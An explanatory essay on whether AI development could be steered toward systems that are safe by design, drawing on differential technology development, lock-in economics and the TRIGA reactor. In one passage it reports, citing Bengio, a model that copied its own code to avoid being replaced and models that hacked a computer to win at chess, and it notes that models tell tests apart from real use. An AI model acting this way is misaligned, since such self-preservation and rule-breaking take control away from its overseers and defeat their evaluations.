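# Could AI development be steered toward systems designed to be safe from the start?

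## The question and how AI systems are built today

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly build a general-purpose system first and make it safer afterwards. A company trains one large model on nearly all the data it can gather, finds out what the model can do, and then adds more training, filters and monitoring to limit unwanted behavior. A developer could instead start with a written description of a system that would be safe and still do what people need, then direct research toward building it.

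A hospital group that wants help finding new drugs could use a general agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal over many steps. The agent can read the literature and propose molecules, but it can also write software, send messages and place orders, so its developer trains it to decline some requests and puts checks around the rest. Alternatively, the group could start by specifying that it needs predictions of how molecules behave, with reasons, and nothing that acts on the outside world. Engineers would then look for a design that meets those requirements with as little as possible that could go wrong. If the design works as hoped, the resulting predictor would mostly lack the hazard that the agent's safeguards have to control.

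Steering a technology means deliberately changing which designs get developed, or in what order. Whether anyone could steer AI toward systems like the predictor depends first on how developers make the agent.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into six stages, which overlap in practice. First, developers collect and clean text, images and other data from across the internet. Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict this data. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, are adjustable. Given a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights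 slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats for billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but is not yet suited to any particular use.

Post-training adapts the model to a particular use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward can come from people who rate the model's answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. This training also produces longer chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and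 from extra computation when the model is used.

Next, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser, a memory and filters. The code that lets a model plan, use tools and take in the results is called scaffolding, and it turns the model into an agent. Developers then release the system, monitor it and update it.

Developers do a little safety work before pretraining, when they remove dangerous material from the data. They do the rest after the base model exists. They use post-training to reward refusals of harmful requests, test the model for dangerous abilities before release, block certain inputs and outputs with filters, and watch for misuse afterwards. Because any one of these measures can fail, developers combine them, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

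On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. So both products have the hazardous abilities, and the safeguards are a separate layer that the company can strengthen or weaken. These safeguards can also block legitimate requests, though Anthropic says Fable 5.2 does this about 55% less often than the previous version.

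### Learned behaviour and specified behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules for the program's behaviour. If a bank's program must refuse transfers above a limit, a line of code compares the amount with the limit, and an auditor can find that line and work out what happens for every possible amount. Nobody writes such a line in a frontier model. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. The internal rule that produces those outputs is a by-product of training, and researchers still understand it poorly. Two models could score alike in training while relying on different rules, and the difference might appear only in situations that the training did not cover.

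This can lead to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives two examples. In one experiment, a model learned that its operators would replace it and inserted its own code into the computer where the new version was going to run. In the other example, models that were about to lose at chess hacked the computer to win. Nobody had programmed these responses. Bengio infers from the copying that the model had an implicit goal of self-preservation, but this is a stronger claim than the behaviour alone supports, since one action fits many possible aims. This ambiguity is part of the problem with learned behaviour, because developers cannot look up the aim in a line of code.

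Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They therefore specify the test results, not the mechanism that produces them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models also increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

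Hand-written software can also be unsafe, because programmers make mistakes and specifications can omit something important. Deep learning, the method behind all these models, became dominant because it handles tasks that hand-programmed systems did poorly, and an approach without any learning would probably lose most of the usefulness. A developer who calls a system safe by design is claiming that its basic construction, and not only its safeguards, makes it safe. For a learned system, that means finding properties that hold because of how engineers built it, regardless of what its weights contain.

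### What the systems could do in late 2026

OpenAI's internal figures give a fairly direct measure of autonomy. In October 2026, its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own products, and the agents still left more than half of the tasks in both groups to people.

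The pace of development has also picked up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, though human researchers remained in control of the work. The evidence for that attribution is hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

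Other findings from the same month point to limits. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on the research organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark trends and real work inside OpenAI and Google is widening.

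These results are compatible because the systems do better on tasks where a machine can check the answer than on tasks a person has to judge. A safer alternative would have to compete with what agents get done at work, which is less than benchmark trends suggest but is increasing quickly.

### Five claims on which the case for steering depends

The case for steering AI toward safer designs holds only if all of the following claims are at least roughly true, and each could turn out to be false.

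1. Designs that differ in safety are technically possible. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he is now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. His own proposal is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without acting. He concedes that his confidence is not common among those who work on catastrophic risk. The claim would fail if every system good enough to be useful acquired aims of its own in training. It would also be in trouble if the safety vanished as soon as somebody added scaffolding, since a few programs wrapped around an honest predictor might make an agent out of it again.

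2. Which design gets developed depends on choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* asserts that present decisions by developers, governments and others will shape the path of AI, but an assertion is all it is. The shift of effort from larger pretraining runs to post-training does show that the field can change direction within a year or two. It changed toward what raised capability, though, and a sceptic can fairly answer that the developers were following the technology. If every competent group would arrive at general agents because they are the cheapest route to capable systems, then choice has little to do with it.

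3. People can tell in advance which design is safer. Testing finished models is already difficult, and a design on paper offers nothing to test. Outsiders face the further problem that companies hold the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment on the ground that the details could serve rivals as a roadmap for going faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He may well be right, and if so, some of what people need in order to judge safety is also what speeds up the thing they are worried about. On the other hand, some properties need no behavioural test. An engineer can establish that a system has no network connection by looking at how it is wired.

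4. The safer design can be useful enough, soon enough, for people to adopt it. Demand currently runs toward capability. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of the company's own business customers, weekly requests per active user to its large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. Capability does not explain everything that customers do, however. Across 19 types of department the correlation between benchmark gains and growth in use was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Timing may be the harder part. If Anthropic's recent pace held, a safer design that took three years to mature would meet a competitor with nearly six years of progress at the old rate behind it, unless the people building the safer design got the same help from AI.

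5. Someone has both the power and the reason to redirect effort. The leading companies plainly have the power. Bengio, in the interview with Goldman, says that many of their leaders share his concerns and yet believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, while competition pushes them toward ever more powerful systems. People outside the companies may have better reasons to want a change and less ability to bring it about. Even their view of what is going on is partly a favour: as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, access for evaluators such as METR is at the discretion of company policy.

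A chain of five claims seems stronger than it is when read one claim at a time. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold about 17% of the time; at 90% each, about 59%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the claims are certainly not independent. For example, a working system that was both safer and good at a valuable job would show that such systems are technically possible and give some company much of the reason it needs to build more. Steering might also fail only in part, working for drug discovery but not for software engineering, where customers want the agent to act.

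### Slowing AI down, and aligning a given model

People often confuse steering AI development with slowing it down, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do in September 2026. Companies could halve their pace and still build the same general agents, or they could change designs without slowing at all. The two interact mainly because slower progress at the frontier would give an alternative design more time to become useful.

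Alignment researchers usually start with a given model or training method and try to make the resulting system pursue the aims people intend. Steering means choosing which system to build in the first place. The two overlap, since a developer who changes the training method to make a system safer is doing some of both. If researchers found a dependable way to align general agents and to confirm that they had done so, most of the safety reason for preferring a more limited design would disappear. Without such a method, a design that leaves out the hazard has an advantage that does not depend on anyone judging the model's aims correctly.

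## What it means to steer a technology

A technological trajectory is the path a technology follows as each improvement builds on earlier design choices. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) described a trajectory as the normal problem-solving that engineers do within a technological paradigm. A paradigm is a shared pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems with chosen scientific principles and materials. Makers of vacuum tubes, for example, spent decades improving tubes that switched electrical signals. The transistor does the same job with different physics, and engineers who adopted it followed a different trajectory, with different problems to solve.

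Dosi attributed the direction of technical progress to technical and economic forces acting on each other. He was arguing against two simpler explanations. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of his paper, "demand-pull" theories treated progress as a choice among options that already existed, while "technology-push" theories left economic activity out. Dosi's account implies at least two ways to steer a technology, by changing what engineers find it natural to try next or by changing what buyers and funders reward.

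People who steer a technology might change the order in which its parts arrive, which of several designs dominates, or whether anyone ever builds a given thing. In AI, for example, researchers might learn to check a model's aims before agents become much more capable, laboratories might mostly use predictors where they would otherwise have used general agents, or everyone might refrain from ever building a system that runs its own research without people.

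### What the completion conjecture rules out

The main reason to doubt that prevention can last is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. For example, if every government stopped funding one line of research, work elsewhere would still improve instruments and theory. Eventually somebody would either reach the same capability by an indirect route or find the neglected route so easy that it took very little effort.

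Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though they could. The conjecture also would not apply if research stopped worldwide, whether through collapse or by agreement.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, offers some historical evidence that imagined technologies eventually get built. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter, and most of the calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s existed by 1991. This evidence is fairly weak, since people remember old ideas that somebody eventually built and forget the rest. Sandberg's argument from the number of actors seems stronger. If twenty laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous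 system was worth building, the chance that at least one would build it is about 64%. Preventing this requires every laboratory to abstain for as long as the danger lasts.

The conjecture is about capabilities, though, and different designs can provide the same capability. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. A world could get automated drug discovery from general agents or from predictors that chemists consult, and the conjecture would be true either way. The conjecture also doesn't specify the order in which capabilities arrive. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that the results may depend on this order and on the laws and institutions in place at the time. People can also choose not to use a capability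 once they have it.

Steering AI toward more limited designs might delay general agents without preventing them. Acting alone over long periods is itself a capability, so if the conjecture is true, somebody will eventually build a system that has it, even if a safer design dominates for thirty years first. The safer design would still change what else existed when the general agent arrived, which might matter a great deal.

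Prevention for a limited time is also more realistic than prevention forever. Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that none worked completely, but some worked well. A 1995 United Nations protocol prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wanted. But US export controls on encryption in the 1990s mostly failed, because code is easy to copy. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Frontier AI meets only the first of these conditions. Training needs conspicuous numbers of specialised chips, although the resulting model is a file that can be copied. Demand is enormous, and several companies and governments make the decisions.

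### Changing the order of arrival

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably could not be stopped, but that people could affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps their sequence. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to speed up research on vaccines, drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons as long as possible.

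The gap between the arrival of a hazard and the arrival of protection against it determines how long people are exposed. If the hazard arrives in year 10 and the protection in year 15, people are exposed for five years. Delaying both by a decade does not shorten the exposure, but bringing the protection forward by three years and delaying the hazard by two eliminates it. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He suggests that if vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that the voyages brought.

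*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, defines each kind in his own chapter.

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that block unauthorised use.
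- A defensive technology reduces the harm and leaves the risky technology as it is. Large quantum computers would be able to break nearly all present encryption, so cryptographers are developing methods that such computers could not break.
- A substitute technology delivers the same benefit with less risk. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread through wild animals by means of a live virus, and a non-viral way of delivering the vaccine might achieve the same end more safely.

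The history of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, shows what can go wrong when safety is added late. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented the locks, that installation lagged for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

A limited AI design that does the work of a general agent would be a substitute. Training that gives an agent better aims would be a safety technology, which Sandberg prefers for AI. He argues that restricting what a system can do works only in certain applications and gives up many of the most valuable ones, such as answering open-ended questions. He also argues that controlling a smart system's motivations looks far more feasible than keeping an unruly one confined. This argument is weaker against a predictor than against a confined agent, because a predictor that works as intended has no unruly aims.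 It still applies to any job where the customer is paying for the system to act.

Differential development also depends on judging which technologies reduce risk, and competent people can get this wrong. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because he thought it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. He acknowledged that superintelligence was also dangerous, but thought people would have to face that danger eventually. Someone who accepted the same principle but feared AI more than nanotechnology would have given the opposite advice. Sandberg thinks the approach works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many, mixed and hard to predict, and AI is clearly one of these.

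Promoting a safer technology has a political advantage over blocking a dangerous one because it does not need everyone's consent. If twenty funders each independently had a 5% chance of deciding to fund a safer design, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. One funder may be enough to get a design built, though probably not enough to make it the standard.

### Acting before the effects are known

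A funder who acts early has to act on little information. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

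The uses of a technology can be hard to foresee early on. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and that American engineers then used a translation in designing the stealth bomber. If Cold War military censors could miss this use, a committee on the future of AI could presumably make a similar mistake.

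But the dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Sandberg suggests that people can anticipate a risk more easily when it comes from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. AI spreads quickly, which makes its risks harder to anticipate. Still, part of the risk follows from a defining feature, since a system that can place orders and run code can do harm that a system without these powers cannot do by itself. Someone choosing between an agent and a predictor knows this in advance, even without knowing what either would learn in training.

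The other half of the dilemma is that a technology becomes harder to change over time. How quickly this happens depends on why users stay with the leading design.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Lock-in is a design's continued dominance because its early lead makes rivals too costly to adopt. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how this can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. His model assumes increasing returns, where each adoption makes a design more attractive to the next adopter. Sometimes this happens because producers gain experience. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. In other cases the reason is compatibility. *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a track gauge,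 which is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

Suppose there are two designs, A and B. One kind of adopter values A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has used either, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a design's value. With *a* earlier adopters of A and *b* of B, this person compares

value of A = 10 + 0.1*a*

value of B = 8 + 0.1*b*

and chooses B when 0.1(*b* − *a*) is greater than 2, that is, when B leads by more than 20. The adopter still likes A better for its own sake. B has simply collected enough experience and company to outweigh the difference.

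We can add a second kind of adopter, who values B at 10 and A at 8, and make each new adopter equally likely to be either kind. At first each person picks the design they prefer, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. Chance eventually puts one design more than 20 ahead, which takes 441 adopters on average if both designs start with no users. From then on both kinds of adopter choose the leader, and each choice increases its lead, so the other design never gets another user.

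*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a formal reconstruction, calculates the value of a head start using the mathematics of "gambler's ruin", in which two players bet until one of them has no money left. With no lead, B has an even chance of winning the whole market. If an early customer buys the first ten units of B, its chance rises to 74%. With the first fifteen it is 86%, and with twenty-one B is certain to win. Under diminishing returns, where each adoption makes a design less attractive, no lead in the reconstruction guarantees a win, and the starting position stops mattering in the long run.

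In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur stressed that small events do not always average out under increasing returns. The winner also need not be the better design. If each adopter in the example instead added 0.2 to A and still only 0.1 to B, A would be worth 30 to our first adopter after 100 adoptions, while B would be worth 18 after 100 adoptions of its own. But if the first twenty-one adopters choose B, everyone after them will too, and nobody will find out how good A would have become.

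In the original example, the cost of undoing the lock-in grows with the lead. Winning an adopter of the first kind back to A costs 3 when B leads by 50, because B is then worth 3 more to that adopter, and 8 when B leads by 100. A government that wanted A to attract these adopters without a subsidy would have to keep paying until B's lead had fallen to 20. If only adopters of the first kind turned up, it would pay 30 of them a total of 46.5 starting from a lead of 50, and 80 of them a total of 324 starting from a lead of 100, about seven times as much. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change such a path, and that expectations can strengthen the lock-in, because people who foresee a winner may adopt it early.

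### The light-water reactor

Economists have used nuclear power to illustrate this theory. Most of the world's power reactors use light water, which is ordinary water. According to the standard lock-in account, light water was inferior to other designs but won because the US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a large head start, and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready.

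Cheryl Rofer, a chemist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, recounts in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015) that Congress authorised the first nuclear submarine in July 1951 and that it was in the water by January 1954. Water suited a submarine reactor because it carried away the heat, slowed the neutrons so that the reaction could continue, and shielded the crew from radiation. In December 1953 President Eisenhower called for peaceful uses of nuclear power, and the quickest way to build a civilian reactor was to adapt a Navy design. Within months work had begun on a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which was running less than four years later. Commercial firms then built larger versions.

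The Navy was in the position of the customer who buys the first twenty-one units. It was choosing an engine for a submarine and had no reason to care which reactor would be best beside a city. Nor did it start from a requirement that the reactor be safe in almost anyone's hands, as the designers of the TRIGA research reactor did. Light water kept the lead it gained from the Navy's choice. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies* (1992) compared ten proposed designs for the next generation of plants, and seven used light water. By then engineers had thousands of reactor-years of experience with it, far more than with any other type.

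Other parts of the story fit badly with the model, in which small chance events settle the outcome, because here a few officials made large, deliberate decisions. Around 1968 Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission and had led the Shippingport team, committed his whole division to a single new design, a breeder reactor that was cooled by liquid metal and would make more fuel than it used. He cut back safety research on light water reactors and ended work on the other alternatives, which might have produced a different successor to them. The prototype breeder was never finished, so part of the lock-in came from a failed attempt at steering.

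Light water was also not clearly inferior. Rofer regrets Shaw's decision but warns that the 1960s experiments on rival designs are "barely proof of concept", whatever their promoters now claim. The rivals' record was mixed at best. Two American reactors cooled by liquid sodium suffered partial meltdowns, in 1955 and 1966, and the Navy put a sodium reactor in its second nuclear submarine but replaced it with a water-cooled one after a few years. Comparing a design that has run for decades with one that exists mostly on paper tends to favor the latter, because its faults have not had time to appear.

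Rofer's most serious charge is that safety research on light-water reactors themselves could have produced the modifications now under discussion in time to prevent the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Both followed a loss of cooling water, the kind of accident Shaw's division stopped studying. Rofer worked in one of the reactor divisions that closed, and nobody can test her claim. But if she is right, the largest missed opportunity may have been a safer version of the winning design, which would not have required breaking any lock-in.

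The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a more general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They separated cases in which history only influenced the outcome from cases in which the outcome was bad and people could have known and done better at the time. They argued that only the second kind is a real failure, and that it is rare because anyone who owns a better design can profit by breaking the lock-in. In the example above, the owner of A could pay the 46.5 and earn it back from later customers. Light water probably does not count as a failure by their test, since nobody in 1953 could have shown that another reactor would turn out better.

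The objection is strong for products whose buyers enjoy the benefits, but weaker for safety. If A is better because it is less likely to harm people who never bought it, its owner cannot charge those people for the advantage. Nobody then has a commercial reason to pay the 46.5, so an inferior design can stay in use even though everyone knows it is inferior.

### How locked in AI is

Hardware is the clearest sign of lock-in in AI. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Neural networks, the kind of system behind every frontier model, lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran it too slowly to show what it could do. Progress accelerated around 2012, when researchers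 trained neural networks on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and which happened to be good at doing many multiplications at once.

The transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, benefited in the same way. In training, it processes all the words of a passage at once, while older recurrent networks had to process them in order, leaving much of a graphics chip idle. Chip makers and programmers have since adapted their products to transformers, so a new type of network has to outperform the transformer on equipment tuned for transformers. As in Arthur's model, each adoption makes the leading technology more valuable.

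Methods of training and use have changed much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, meaning one trained to produce long chains of thought. Other companies followed within months, and work on these models made up much of the field's quick shift toward post-training.

The companies kept the transformer, the chips and pretraining when they made this shift. A reasoning model is the older kind of model with more training. The change was cheap because nearly everything the companies had already paid for remained useful. It is therefore poor evidence that they could move as quickly to a design that needed different foundations.

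Suppose that in the worked example each adopter of one design also adds value to the other, because the two share chips, software or data. If every adoption adds 0.1 to the chosen design and 0.08 to its rival, a lead of one adopter is worth only 0.02. The adopter who prefers A now stays with it until B leads by more than 100, instead of 20. At a lead of 150, winning this person back requires adding 1 to A's value, compared with 13 when nothing carries over. How firmly general agents are locked in therefore depends less on the size of their lead than on how much of the chips, software and data behind it a safer design could use.

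A predictor built from a standard network and trained for a different purpose could use most of it, while a system that replaced learned weights with rules people can read could use very little. Agents also have advantages that even a similar alternative would not share. According to Sandberg, the technology that arrives first shapes what comes later by attracting investment, setting standards, forming public attitudes and influencing regulation. Companies that connect agents to their email, payments and code are making this kind of investment, and a system that only predicts would have no use for most of those connections.

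Using AI to develop AI could widen the leading design's lead or help its rivals. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to such help, so the leading design is now speeding up its own improvement. This is a stronger form of increasing returns than solar panels or railways had. But an agent that writes software for the next agent could also write software for a predictor. The effect depends on who has access to the agents and what they ask them to build.

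## Safety built into a design and safety added to it

Steering AI toward safer designs requires a way to tell which designs are safer before anyone builds them. Chemical engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The works processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Only a small part of it reacted on each pass, so many tonnes were always circulating, hot and under pressure. When a temporary pipe failed, the liquid escaped as a cloud of vapour and ignited.

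The disaster inspired Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI to give a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", as Santo, Rose and colleagues recount in *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023). Engineers at the time mostly accepted whatever quantity of dangerous material a process required, then added equipment to control it. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether the plant needed so much of the material, or any at all.

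*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) defines a hazard as a property of a material, or of the conditions of its use, that could cause harm. Chlorine gas, for example, is toxic no matter how good its tank is. Inherent safety comes from the hazard being absent or small. An added safeguard is a part, rule or training step that controls a hazard the design still contains. Engineers have four main strategies for making a design inherently safer.

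- **Minimise** the amount of dangerous material. One European company stored many tonnes of phosgene, a poisonous gas, for use in making other chemicals. Its engineers built a unit that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight into the next process, with no storage in between.
- **Substitute** something less dangerous. Manufacturers used to make acrylate esters, which go into paints and plastics, by a process that involved acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride. Most now start from propylene, and the main remaining hazard is fire.
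- **Moderate** the conditions. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. If it leaks, the dangerous cloud reaches up to ten times less far.
- **Simplify** the plant so that people make fewer mistakes. Santo and colleagues describe a plant where workers had installed relief valves backwards because both ends looked the same. The plant changed the fittings so that each valve would go in only one way round.

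Some hazard nearly always remains, and Hendershot ranks the ways of dealing with it, usually from most to least reliable, as inherent, passive, active and procedural. One of his examples is a lawn mower. A string trimmer has no blade, so its protection against cuts is inherent. The metal deck over a mower's blade is passive protection, because it works just by being there. A switch that stops the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active, since it has to detect something and respond. Safety shoes are procedural, because they protect only people who remember to wear them. Each step down the ranking adds something else that can fail, although a good alarm may well be better than a badly made wall.

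### A reactor that schoolchildren could not blow up

The TRIGA, a small nuclear reactor for research and training, is a clear example of a design that began with a safety requirement. In the summer of 1956 a new company, General Atomic, brought physicists to San Diego, where Edward Teller led a group working on a safe reactor. Teller thought the public would accept reactors only if they were really safe. Freeman Dyson, another member of the group, says in Web of Stories' *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics* that Teller meant a crowd of schoolchildren could do anything they liked in the control room without causing an explosion.

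Teller's group turned this into an engineering requirement. The reactor had to settle into a stable state, with its fuel undamaged, even if somebody pulled out all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction, at once. The protection had to come from the fuel because Teller did not consider "engineered safety" good enough, according to *History, Development and Future of TRIGA Research Reactors* (2016), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

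When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases fast neutrons that can split other nuclei. Slow neutrons are much better at this, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Hydrogen works well because its nucleus weighs about the same as a neutron and takes up much of the neutron's energy when they collide. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the hydrogen is in the water. If the power surges, the fuel heats up in a fraction of a second, while the water is still cool and keeps slowing neutrons down.

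The TRIGA's designers put much of the hydrogen inside the fuel, about half of it by the account in Scientific American. The fuel rods are a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, a compound of zirconium and hydrogen. IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training course for operators, explains what then happens when someone pulls out the control rods:

1. Fewer neutrons disappear into the rods, so the chain reaction grows and the fuel heats up.
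2. The hydrogen heats up at practically the same moment, because it is part of the same solid.
3. Hydrogen atoms in the hot crystal vibrate more, and they can pass energy to a neutron in steps of about 0.14 electronvolts. A slow neutron has only about 0.025, so one such collision makes it more than six times as energetic.
4. The faster neutron is less likely to split a uranium nucleus and more likely to escape from the fuel rod, which is less than 4 centimetres thick. The cool water outside slows it again and may absorb it.
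5. Fewer neutrons cause fission, and the power falls.

Dyson called this the warm neutron principle. Heating also slows the reaction in ordinary reactor fuel, because hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons, but that effect provides only 15 to 20% of the total slowing in the TRIGA. Altogether, each degree Celsius of heating reduces the number of new fissions per fission by about 0.01%. If pulling out the rods made each generation of fissions 1% larger than the one before, heating the fuel by about 100 °C would cancel the growth.

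The designers also limited how much could go wrong. *Design of a 10-kw Reactor for Isotope Production, Research and Training Purposes*, by Koutz, Taylor and colleagues, describes a first version with so little spare fuel that removing every rod would add about 0.5% to the reaction. A very fast runaway needs about 0.8%. In Kletz's terms this was minimising, some twenty years before his lecture. In tests up to July 1958, the largest sudden increase the engineers tried raised the power to a peak of 0.35 megawatts (MW), and the hottest fuel they measured warmed by only 90 °C.

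The engineers soon tried much larger surges. According to the IAEA, at a public ceremony in June 1959 the physicist Niels Bohr pulled a switch that sent a TRIGA reactor to about 1,500 MW, and its power dropped to 0.5 MW without anyone intervening. In Web of Stories' *How the warm neutron principle works*, Dyson remembered the peak as 1,000 MW. Either figure is comparable to the output of a large power station, though the surge lasted only milliseconds.

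By early 2015 there had been 69 TRIGAs in 23 countries, of which 38 were still running. (General Atomics, in *TRIGA History*, counts 66 in 24 countries.) The first ran at 10 kilowatts and soon afterwards at 250. The manufacturer now offers models from 20 kilowatts to 16 megawatts, but most of those in use produce 1 megawatt or less. Many are in ordinary buildings on university campuses. The IAEA knows of no serious incident at any of them in nearly sixty years.

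### Why the result does not carry over to power stations

The IAEA rarely calls the TRIGA simply "inherently safe". It usually adds "for reactivity insertion events", which means sudden increases in the chain reaction. The qualification matters because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Fission leaves behind radioactive fragments, and no arrangement of hydrogen can stop them from decaying. Their decay initially gives off about 5 to 6% of the reactor's full power, according to Wikipedia's *Loss-of-coolant accident*.

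In a 250-kilowatt TRIGA, 6% of full power is 15 kilowatts, spread over dozens of fuel rods. If all the water drained away, air flowing past the rods would keep them cool enough. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and 6% of that is 180 megawatts, more than ten times the full power of the largest TRIGA. At both Three Mile Island and Fukushima, decay heat melted the fuel after the chain reaction had stopped.

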